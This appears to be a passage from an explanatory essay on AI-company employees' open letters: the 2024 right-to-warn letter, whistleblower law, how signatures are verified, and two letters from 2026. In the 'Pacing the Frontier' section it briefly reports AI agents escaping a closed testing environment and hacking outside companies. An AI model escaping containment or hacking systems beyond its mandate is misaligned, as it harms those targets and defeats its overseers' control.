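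The day after Piper's report, Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the provision and that he had not known about it (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). In his post, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he accepted responsibility and said the provision should never have been in any document. Even if OpenAI never cancelled anyone's equity, the provision could have kept people quiet, because they could not be sure that the company wouldn't cancel theirs.

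On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", according to Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also released most of them from the ban on criticism. The signers published their letter 12 days later, after OpenAI had fixed much of the problem for its own former staff. They were asking for a lasting commitment from both OpenAI and other companies.

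### The four principles

The signers asked companies to commit to four principles.

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. The company will provide a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former employees can raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
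3. The company will support "a culture of open criticism" and let current and former employees take their concerns to the public as well, provided they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. The company will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

In return, the signers accepted that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, employees should use it before going public. This gave managers worried about leaks a reason to set one up.

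But the signers did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. A manager could fairly object that an employee who lost an argument may sincerely believe the process failed, and that competitors will read whatever she publishes. An employee could reply that a company is unlikely to judge its own process inadequate. The signers could have proposed that the independent organisation decide, which would have given both sides some protection.

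### Why they did not wait for a crowd

The letter contains no explanation of why it had only 13 signers, but fear of retaliation may have been one reason. The signers wrote that some of them reasonably feared it, and colleagues with the same fear would have been reluctant to sign a letter asking for protection until they had that protection. If the organisers had waited for hundreds of names, they might never have published. In threshold terms, they had found the people who would sign with few others or none, and could expect the next group to sign only after many more people had.

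Another two months of collecting signatures might have added some names, but journalists would probably also have lost interest. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn* connected the letter with several recent events at OpenAI. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led a safety team together, had both left. A week before the letter, the company had announced a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its directors.

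Extra signatures would also have helped less than they did in November 2023, when they strengthened a threat to resign. Most of the right-to-warn signers had already resigned, so they had no labour to withhold.

### What makes a short list persuasive

An open letter needs many signatures to show that many people want something or are prepared to act, but a few can be enough to show that something is true if the signers are in a position to know. For example, one researcher who has seen the results of an unpublished safety test is a better source on that test than a thousand colleagues who have not. This matters for the right-to-warn letter because its signers stressed that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work.

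The signers did not disclose any such results. They listed risks that governments, scientists and the companies had already acknowledged, from entrenched inequality to human extinction. Their inside knowledge therefore mainly supported their claims about confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation, which they had experienced themselves. It gave readers less reason to change their minds about how dangerous the technology was.

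Readers may also take a signature more seriously if the signer had something to lose. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has a serious safety problem, then learns that a randomly chosen employee has signed a letter about it. If signing carries no risk, perhaps half the staff would sign if the problem were real, and a quarter would sign to be agreeable even if it were not. The signature is then twice as likely if the problem is real, so the reader's estimate rises from 50% to 67%.

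Suppose instead that signing puts $2 million at risk, so only 2% would sign if the problem were real and 0.1% if it were not. A signature is then 20 times as likely if the problem is real, and it raises her estimate to 95%. It would take four or five signatures that put no money at risk to convince her as much, even if those employees had decided independently. OpenAI's staff in 2023 could see the count as they signed, so each of their signatures added less evidence.

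The right-to-warn signers faced different risks. Kokotajlo took his largest known risk when he refused the exit agreement. By 4 June OpenAI had promised not to cancel vested equity, so signing the letter that day was less risky than his earlier refusal, though anyone who knew about the refusal had good reason to take him seriously. Nanda signed demands that applied to his own employer under his own name. The four current OpenAI employees risked their jobs, but reduced that risk by staying anonymous.

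The endorsements helped with a different problem, which was that most readers could not judge whether a former OpenAI researcher was a serious scientist or a crank. Many had heard of Hinton, and his support, with that of Bengio and Russell, showed them that respected scientists found the signers' concerns reasonable. The three could not confirm what had happened inside OpenAI, because they knew about it only from others. But like the academics who supported Google's employees in 2018, they could speak without fear of being fired by the company.

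### Four signers whom nobody can look up

Without its anonymous signers, the letter would have come from six former employees and one current one. OpenAI could have argued that the former employees were out of date or resentful. Both arguments were harder to make against the four anonymous signers who still worked at OpenAI, because they could see how the company currently worked and had chosen to stay.

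Readers cannot tell from the letter whether these four anonymous signers worked on safety or in sales, how senior they were, or what they had seen. Nor can they confirm that there were four. The named signers risked their reputations by appearing beside them, so an invention is unlikely, but the letter does not mention anyone verifying the anonymous signatures.

The anonymous signatures also fit the signers' complaint about retaliation. Current staff who feared it would probably hide their names, and every current OpenAI employee on the list did. This is only weak evidence of fear, since people also stay anonymous to avoid journalists or arguments with colleagues.

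An anonymous signature is of limited use to colleagues. An OpenAI employee with similar worries learned that at least four people at the company shared them, but not whom to approach. One name from her own department might have helped her more than four anonymous signatures.

### Whether 13 signatures suggest weak support

Four current OpenAI employees signed the letter, equal to about 0.5% of the company's staff in November 2023, whereas 747 had signed the letter asking for Altman's return. A sceptic could argue that more people would have signed if the exit agreements and the risks were as serious as the signers believed.

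The strength of this objection depends on how many people the organisers asked to sign, a number the letter does not include. Eleven signatures would suggest strong agreement if the organisers had approached 15 people, but would suggest that most people disagreed or were afraid if they had approached 1,000.

The number of people asked to sign also affects how much a risky signature proves. In the earlier example, 0.1% of employees would sign even if there were no serious problem. If the organisers had asked 1,000 people, they could expect one mistaken signature, so a single name would prove little. Ten names would be much harder to attribute to mistakes.

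The objection is strongest against any claim to represent AI workers. Thirteen names could not show that most staff at OpenAI or Google DeepMind supported the four principles, and managers could fairly say so. The objection is much weaker against claims of fact. Piper showed that OpenAI's exit agreements existed by reading one, and 700 signatures would not have made that evidence stronger. An organiser can reasonably publish a claim of this kind with a few well-placed signers, but needs broader support to speak for the workforce.

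Some observers doubted that any letter would help. Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI insiders’ latest open letter is a warning against AI* responded to the right-to-warn letter with "Another day, another open letter" and asked whether each new appeal was having less effect. Unlike a general warning about AI, the letter asked for specific promises that readers could later check.

### California's law and the federal bill

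The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks were not yet regulated. Legislators have since tried to fill that gap in two ways.

California enacted SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI systems, in September 2025. It protects employees who report "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, and that it is unclear how many people that includes. The danger must also be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. All employees are protected when they report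 violations of the law, including a large developer's misleading statements about its safety practices.

The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, so for them the fine is at most 0.002% of annual revenue. A lawsuit may worry them more, since an employee who proves retaliation can win damages and a court order.

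Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. The bill would bar employers from punishing people for reporting a failure to respond to "a substantial and specific danger" from AI. It would cover contractors and former employees. Whistleblowers could complain to the Secretary of Labor and, after 180 days without a final decision, go to court. Those who won would get their jobs back with double back pay.

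Suppose a contractor testing a model concludes that the model could help someone carry out a chemical attack on 30 people. SB 53 would probably not protect her, because she is not an employee and 30 people is below the law's threshold. Legislators removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections before passing it, according to records of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The federal bill would cover her if she reasonably believed that the danger was substantial and specific and that the company had failed to respond properly.

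The federal bill has made little progress on its own. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, lists no action since the day Grassley introduced it, when the Senate referred it to committee. So in June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, as Sayidali and colleagues describe. Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill in July over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). The defence bill was still before Congress on 6 October, the date of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

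### Each principle by late 2026

OpenAI has published more about its whistleblowing rules than other AI developers, so its policy is the easiest to compare with the letter.

| Principle | OpenAI | SB 53 (in force) | Federal bill (not passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bans on criticism or threats to equity | Released most former staff and promised not to cancel vested equity | Forbids contracts that stop employees reporting catastrophic risks or violations | No contract could waive its protections |
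| Anonymous process reaching the board, regulators and an independent body | Anonymous line run by its compliance team | Anonymous internal channel with quarterly reports to the board | Does not require one |
| Open criticism, including in public | Allows reports to authorities | Protects reports to authorities and managers, not the public | Same |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information as a last resort | Not granted, except where the law protects it | Not granted | Not granted |

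Of the signers' requests, OpenAI came closest to meeting the one on agreements against criticism, but it acted before they published the letter. SB 53 now restricts such agreements at other companies too. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the law bars rules and contracts that prevent employees from reporting catastrophic risks or violations to the authorities or to managers. A company might still ask a departing employee not to criticise it in the press.

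According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, whistleblowers also complained about OpenAI's exit agreements in July 2024 to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees American financial markets. They said the agreements could have penalised workers who took concerns to federal regulators.

**An anonymous process.** In April 2024, two months before the letter, OpenAI opened its Integrity Line, which takes anonymous reports. In October 2024 it became the first leading AI developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a non-profit that supports insiders and campaigns for companies to publish such policies.

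OpenAI expanded its policy from three pages to 13 in January 2026. In the new version, OpenAI (2026) treats AI safety concerns as a separate category and states that it cannot use an anonymous report's metadata to identify the sender. The compliance team reviews each concern with experts and decides whether to pass it to senior leaders or to a committee of the board. Employees have no way described in the policy to appeal the team's decision, and the process does not include an independent organisation. Outside the European Union, the policy does not clearly cover former employees, whom the letter's signers wanted to include.

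AIWI judged that the revision fully or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, and called the policy the most comprehensive at any leading AI company. It also warned that employees may not be able to enforce a company policy in court. SB 53 adds some legal force by requiring large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and inform the board every quarter. But the Institute for Law & AI notes that the law does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify who made a report.

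AIWI cites research showing that people who reported internally account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. The share may be high because most people tell their employer first, so it does not prove that internal reporting is more dangerous than going to a regulator. It is still a good reason for an employee to consult a lawyer before using even an anonymous reporting line.

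Other companies have disclosed less. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI and Anthropic reported having unpublished policies, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. Anthropic has since published a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous models. As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published a whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI. Two of the 13 signers had worked at Google DeepMind, one of the two companies the signers came from, so the letter had no visible effect there on this principle.

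**Open criticism.** OpenAI's policy allows staff to report concerns to regulators, the police or Congress without telling the company first, but it lists "media leaks" as an example of misconduct. It is also hard to tell from a written policy whether staff feel free to disagree. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called mishandling sensitive information. Koch and two co-authors argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the company was punishing contact with outside evaluators.

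**Confidential information as a last resort.** No company is known to have accepted this principle in full. When OpenAI published the 2026 policy, it said that it still prohibited current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects, and cited national security (OpenAI, 2026). That is a serious reason, since a description of a model's weaknesses could help people exploit them.

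European law comes closest to what the signers wanted. OpenAI acknowledges in its policy that EU law may protect public disclosure if an employee has reported a concern and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. A researcher in Dublin may therefore be able to go to the press legally when a colleague in San Francisco could lose her job for it.

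### How much came from the letter

Before the letter was published on 4 June 2024, OpenAI had already opened its anonymous line, released most former staff from the ban on criticism and promised not to touch their equity. Its publication therefore cannot have caused these changes, although some signers, especially Kokotajlo, had helped bring them about. One employee's refusal to sign an exit agreement and one journalist's report did more to end those agreements than the letter's 13 signatures did.

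It is harder to tell what caused the later changes. AIWI says OpenAI's decision to publish its policy followed the revelations about the exit agreements, and does not mention the letter. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun its 2026 revision before receiving the group's criticisms. OpenAI also had to comply with SB 53, which it refers to in the policy.

Both sets of legislators made an argument close to the signers'. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Senator Chuck Grassley's office, said restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discouraged AI employees from speaking to the government. The California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that experts who warn of risks clearly needed protection, given how complex and opaque AI models are and how little oversight they receive. The letter may have influenced both, but so may Piper's reports, and the main legal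 idea was not new. Federal law has for decades protected government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger, so Grassley could have borrowed the phrase from that law.

The companies' lobbying suggests that the letter did not persuade them. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did support SB 53, which does not protect public disclosure.

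Advocates still use the letter, which is the clearest sign of its influence. Sayidali and colleagues cited it in August 2026 when they urged Congress to pass stronger protections, and quoted its complaint about confidentiality agreements. Without the letter, a senator could more easily have treated Kokotajlo's case as one man's dispute with his former employer.

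## Verifying signatures and gathering them across rival companies: two letters of 2026

Readers of the right-to-warn letter had to trust that the four OpenAI employees who signed it anonymously existed. In 2026 hundreds of employees of competing AI companies signed two more letters, many of them anonymously. Organisers of such letters have to decide whose names to show, how to check them and when to release the list.

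### Choices for a signature list

| Choice | Credibility | Safety | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show all names | High, since anyone can look up a signer | Low, since managers can read the list too | Slow if people are afraid |
| Hide all names | Depends on trust in the organisers | Higher, unless the organisers' records leak | Faster among frightened staff |
| Let each signer choose | Named signers vouch for the rest by appearing beside them | Each signer decides her own risk | Usually fastest, since it suits both groups |
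| Check by work email | Good for current staff | The employer's mail system may keep a trace | Minutes |
| Check by document, such as a staff badge | Good unless someone forges it | No trace at work, but organisers hold a sensitive file | Hours or days |
| Ask colleagues to review the names | Good in a small firm, poor in a large one | Colleagues see who signed | Slow and uneven |
| Show signatures live | Readers can watch the list grow | Early signers stand almost alone | Fast, unless it stalls |
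| Publish once a conditional pledge is met | Strong first impression | Nobody appears unless enough others do | Nothing at first, then everyone at once |

Signers who give their names cannot control who uses the list later. In 2003 Venezuelans petitioned for a referendum on removing President Hugo Chávez, and a legislator allied with him then put the signers' names online. *The Price of Political Opposition* (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2011) found that after the list came out, the earnings of people identified as opponents fell by about 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. No company has a government's reach, but recruiters at other firms can also search the names on an open letter.

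Organisers can withhold a signer's name but still show her employer, department or seniority. Each added detail makes her signature more useful to colleagues but also makes her easier to identify. "An engineer at Google" could be any of tens of thousands of people, while "a senior engineer in robotics safety, London" might be one of three. Organisers could refuse to display any description that fits fewer than, say, 20 employees.

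### Checking that a signer works where she says

The quickest way to verify a signer is by email. On the Leiden Declaration's *Verify by Email* page, for example, a signer enters her address and receives a single-use link that works for 20 minutes. After clicking it, she enters the name she wants displayed. If she used an institutional address, the site can show a badge beside her signature. The check proves that she can open that mailbox but doesn't confirm her job.

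An employee's work mailbox belongs to the company, so an administrator could search the mail system for everyone who received a message from the organisers. This would produce a list of possible signers even if the published letter hides their names. The list would also include people who requested a link and then decided not to sign, which gives the signers a little cover.

A signer can avoid this by photographing her staff badge or a payslip and sending it from a personal account on her own phone. The organisers then hold a document that could identify her if it leaked, and such documents are easy to forge with image-editing software. Somebody also has to look at each one, which would take 45 hours for 900 documents at three minutes each, whereas software can check email addresses automatically.

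Besides taking up the organisers' time, delay may lead people who have signed but cannot find their names to decide that the organisers are disorganised and stop recommending the letter. Hesitant colleagues also see a count that is too low.

Colleagues who review the list can catch mistakes that an email check misses, such as a former employee whose account still works. But they can't check signers whose names are hidden, and in a company of 10,000 they can't assume that an unfamiliar name is fake. Their review therefore works best as a second check on named signers, in teams small enough for people to know one another.

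### Publishing only if enough people pledge

With conditional pledges, an organiser might tell colleagues that she will publish the letter if 50 people pledge by Friday and delete the names otherwise. Anyone who would sign alongside 49 others can then pledge without risking being one of only a few signatories. The outcome depends heavily on the number the organiser picks.

In the firm of 100 described earlier, a live count stopped at 30 because the next 20 employees would each sign only if 40 others did, and another 30 only if 50 others did. If everyone there knows the condition and answers honestly, conditional pledges have these results.

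| Pledges needed before publication | Pledges received | Final signature count |
|---|---|---|
| 30 or fewer | 5 to 30 | 30 |
| 31 to 40 | 30 | None, because the organiser does not publish |
| 41 to 50 | 50 | 80 |
| 51 to 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 81 or more | 80 | None |

A condition of 35 is worse than no condition, because it loses the 30 signatures that a live count would have collected. With a condition of 45, the organiser gets 50 pledges, and once she publishes them, the 30 people who will sign only if 50 others have also sign.

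She could avoid guessing by asking each colleague to state their own condition. She would then publish the largest group in which everyone's condition is met, which is 80 people here. This takes more explaining, and colleagues must trust her with a record of how nervous each of them is.

Conditional pledges can also discourage free riding. If a letter has exactly 80 supporters and needs 80 signatures to go ahead, no supporter can leave signing to the others, because the letter fails if even one doesn't sign. But it also fails if one supporter is on holiday, so an organiser would be wise to set the threshold a little below the expected support.

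Verification matters more with conditional pledges than with a live list, and it has to happen before the organiser publishes the names. Suppose she needs 51 pledges to publish, and 15 of the first 51 are false. If she publishes and then removes the false names the next day, 36 real signers remain. Some of them had agreed to appear only with 50 others, but their names are already public.

### "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026

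In early 2026 Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on permission for "all lawful use", according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI.

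Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" and to keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that the organisers said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group. Because they worked for neither Google nor OpenAI, the companies could not dismiss them, which removed the greatest danger organisers usually face. But employees had to give personal details to outsiders, and readers could wonder who was behind the letter.

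The organisers used email checks to verify signatures, let people sign anonymously and promised to delete anonymous signers' data within 24 hours. Deletion limits how many people a leak can expose. If 30 people a day sign anonymously for 15 days, organisers who delete the data after a day never hold more than about 30 identities, instead of 450 by the end.

Organisers who have deleted a signer's details may not notice if she signs again. To catch duplicates, they could keep a code computed from each email address instead of the address, and compare new codes with old ones. The calculation needs a secret key. Work addresses are easy to guess, so without a key the employer could compute every employee's code and look for matches.

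The organisers admitted that some false and duplicate entries had got through, but Engadget described all the signers as verified current employees. A few bad entries among hundreds barely change the count, but they give critics a reason to doubt the rest, especially the anonymous half, which only the organisers can check. Admitting the errors was sensible because a company that found them first could have used them to discredit the whole list. Organisers could also let a journalist examine a random sample of anonymous entries before deleting them, if signers had agreed in advance.

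The count roughly quadrupled in under two weeks.

| Time | Google | OpenAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February, 5:30 pm Pacific time | Over 160 | Over 40 | Over 200 |
| Soon afterwards | 175 | Nearly 50 | About 225 |
| 27 February or shortly after | Almost 400 | Over 50 | Over 450 |
| By 10 March | Not reported | Not reported | Nearly 900 |

The rows come from Axios, The Decoder, Engadget and Nolan, in that order. TechRadar rounded the final figure up to almost a thousand. Even 900 people were less than half a percent of the two workforces combined, though most of Google's staff do not work on AI models and may never have seen the letter.

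About half of the 450 signatories had given their names, so a hesitant employee at Google could look for people she knew among the around 200 from the two companies who had signed openly.

### When knowing where others stand is enough

The organisers argued that the Pentagon's pressure "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Whether they were right depends on what a company gains by giving in when its rivals do not.

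Suppose two companies are negotiating with the Pentagon. If both insist on their limits, the Pentagon accepts those limits and gives each company a $100 million contract. A company that drops its limits loses $50 million through resignations and bad publicity. If only one company drops its limits, the other gets nothing.

| The other company | Hold out | Give in, if the lone supplier is paid $120 million | Give in, if the lone supplier is paid $200 million |
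|---|---|---|---|
| Holds out | $100 million | $70 million | $150 million |
| Gives in | $0 | $50 million | $50 million |

When a lone supplier gets $120 million, each company does best by holding out as long as the other does, so the only obstacle is fear that the other will give in. This is the situation the organisers described. A company should hold out if it is at least 62.5% sure that its rival will, and a letter signed by the rival's engineers might raise its confidence from 50% to 70%.

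When a lone supplier wins both contracts, worth $200 million together, each company earns more by giving in, whatever its rival does. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Learning that the rival will refuse doesn't give a company a reason to refuse too, because it means both contracts are available. For both to refuse, the companies would need an agreement with penalties, or employees whose resignations would cost more than the extra contract was worth.

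What happened next looks more like the second case. OpenAI knew Anthropic's position because Anthropic had refused in public, and Nolan reported that OpenAI made its own deal within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks. But OpenAI said it made the deal to calm the dispute and had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms, which a company would not do if its main aim was to be the only supplier.

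Executives at Google could learn from the letter what some engineers at OpenAI wanted, but those engineers did not decide whether OpenAI would sign. The Pentagon also had another supplier, since Elon Musk's company xAI had agreed to classified work earlier that week. A united refusal by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have narrowed the Pentagon's options but not eliminated them.

### What OpenAI and Google agreed with the Pentagon

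On Friday 27 February, the day after the first count in the table, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon the same day and published an account of it on 28 February.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract allowed the military to use the system for "all lawful purposes". It barred the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so that clause would not forbid the use where no rule required human control.

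OpenAI answered that, besides relying on the clause, it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety systems and involve its own security-cleared staff. It also said the contract referred to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so the government could not loosen the limits by changing the rules. The two sides disagree about whether technical controls and existing law can replace a flat prohibition, and outsiders could not inspect the controls.

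Within days OpenAI was renegotiating. According to Fortune (2026), Altman wrote in an internal memo that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the deal and had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". On 2 March OpenAI announced new wording that bars the military from using the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans. The wording also covers personal data the government buys from companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported Altman as saying that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would not use the service, and OpenAI said supplying them would require a new agreement.

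The amended contract came closer to what the signers wanted on surveillance, although the word "intentionally" leaves room for dispute about data the military collects by accident. The amendments added nothing on weapons. Altman did not credit the letter in his published remarks, and he had other reasons to reconsider. The deal had drawn public criticism, including from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called OpenAI's approach "safety theater". The letter may have added to the pressure, but how much is unknown.

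Google took longer to sign. More than 100 of its AI employees had separately written to Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, asking for the same limits, The Decoder reported, and in April others wrote to the chief executive. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google signed an amended contract on 27 April. The contract permits "any lawful government purpose", according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026).

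Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) described Google's Pentagon contract as reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's. OpenAI had kept "full discretion" over its safety systems, while Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected publicly that Google "can't veto usage". A Google spokesperson said the company still believed AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

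Both companies said they shared the signers' aims, and both signed contracts that the signers had reason to find too weak. Demands that a company refuse something are hard to check when the company can say its contract already rules it out.

Some employees continued to support Anthropic after the Pentagon carried out its threat and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. When Anthropic sued in March, more than 30 OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, including Dean, filed a supporting brief within hours, signing in a personal capacity. Judges weigh a brief's arguments rather than count its signers, so 30 well-informed people could be enough. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's deal, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got".

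### "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026

The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had a different addressee and much more powerful signers. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees of the leading AI companies published the letter a week later. The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

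The signers wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, with AI systems building better AI systems. Progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody had the tools to slow everyone down together.

They asked only that the US government back international work on the technical methods and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

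The signers asked only for the means to slow AI development later, although ABC7 Los Angeles reported this as a call to slow it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The wording allowed people who disagreed about slowing down now to sign, and some explained their views in comments beside their names. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option of slowing down. David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing AI could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to one improvised in a crisis. Lauren Deason of Meta wanted "much more clarity" about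 what the phrase meant.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi attributed the broad support to the drafters' decisions to separate preparing to act from acting, to write "pace" instead of "pause" or "slowdown", and not to spell out the worst dangers. In a later post, *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi argued that most signers wanted AI to advance at least as fast as the letter's opponents did, and feared only a much faster pace. If so, the two camps disagreed more about how fast AI would advance if left alone than about how fast it should.

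A mild request lowers people's thresholds, the number of co-signers they need to see before signing. An employee who would join a call for a slowdown only with thousands of others might sign a request for planning with a few dozen. "We Will Not Be Divided" had less room to moderate its request, since it asked two companies to refuse a specific deal within days.

### Common knowledge of what?

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines and the first name on the list, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He was careful to call the need "possible". A letter can establish common knowledge only of what all its signers agreed to, and these signers agreed only that coordination mechanisms might be needed.

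Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, expected the letter to show more than it could. He wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the various companies all see that the others "also think we need to slow this down". But Hadfield and Sawyer had signed without believing a slowdown was needed, and the four employers with the most signers were all American. The letter could show an official in Beijing that many American AI researchers wanted a way to coordinate, but not what Chinese researchers wanted.

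By contrast, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns AI could cause human extinction, thought the letter played down the danger, though he called it "decent by the standards of 2024". In his view, experts disagree about whether AI has a 2% to 20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, but the signers opened by saying only that a better future was "not guaranteed". He wrote that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once.

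He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks", because the public might take it to mean AI models that break out of tests and hack companies, while signers might mean machines that replace humanity. He suggested saying that society may need the option to "stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He was still glad the statement existed and thanked its coordinators.

Thezvi agreed that Soares's version was better but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signers, and said the ambiguity was deliberate. Vague wording attracts more signers but makes each signature less informative, so the best choice depends on the reader. A legislator would learn more about how widespread concern is from 1,300 signatures on a mild text, and more about how bad things could get from 200 on a blunt one. Nobody tested the blunt version, so the number of signatures it would have lost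 is a guess.

### How many signed, and from where

In *Pacing the Frontier*, GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on 28 July, the day of publication. The list had 1,134 signers, of whom 867 gave their names and 267 did not.

| Employer | Signers on 28 July | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
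| Others | 18 | 2% |

*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) records 1,324 signatures by 2 August. About 86% of them were there on the first day, which suggests that the organisers had gathered most of them privately and released them together. By contrast, "We Will Not Be Divided" appeared in the press with about 200 names and gained most of its signatures afterwards.

The signers included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. Ilya Sutskever, who had signed the OpenAI staff letter in 2023, also signed, now at his new company. Thezvi noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

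On the evening of publication, Andrew Trask estimated what share of each workforce had signed, in figures that thezvi reproduced.

| Company | Signers | Estimated staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These percentages are rough. Trask took staff numbers from LinkedIn, where people describe their own jobs, and counted signers by searching the letter's web page for each company's name, which also finds mentions in comments. The Google figure has a larger problem because the signers include people from elsewhere in Google, such as a security officer in its cloud business, but the staff number of 10,219 is far below the company's total. The 199 signers would be about 0.1% of the nearly 200,000 employees of Google's parent company.

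The ranking is more reliable than the percentages, because no plausible error would close a threefold gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. But the gap does not show that Anthropic's staff were three times as worried, because Anthropic's chief executive had signed, while OpenAI's and Google's had not, and the organisers may have had more contacts at Anthropic. The organisers also seem to have focused on prominent people, as thezvi observed, so the list represents senior researchers better than AI workers in general.

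### What changes when management signs

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Anthropic said "We support this petition" and cited its own research on AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, because the world might one day need to pace AI progress.

An employee whose chief executive has signed has little reason to fear retaliation for signing too. About 24% of the signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" were anonymous, compared with roughly half on "We Will Not Be Divided", which is consistent with less fear of retaliation. The comparison is loose, because nearly half the signers in July worked at Anthropic, whose staff were not among those asked to sign in February. Some of the 267 anonymous signers may have been worried about future employers or online abuse rather than their managers.

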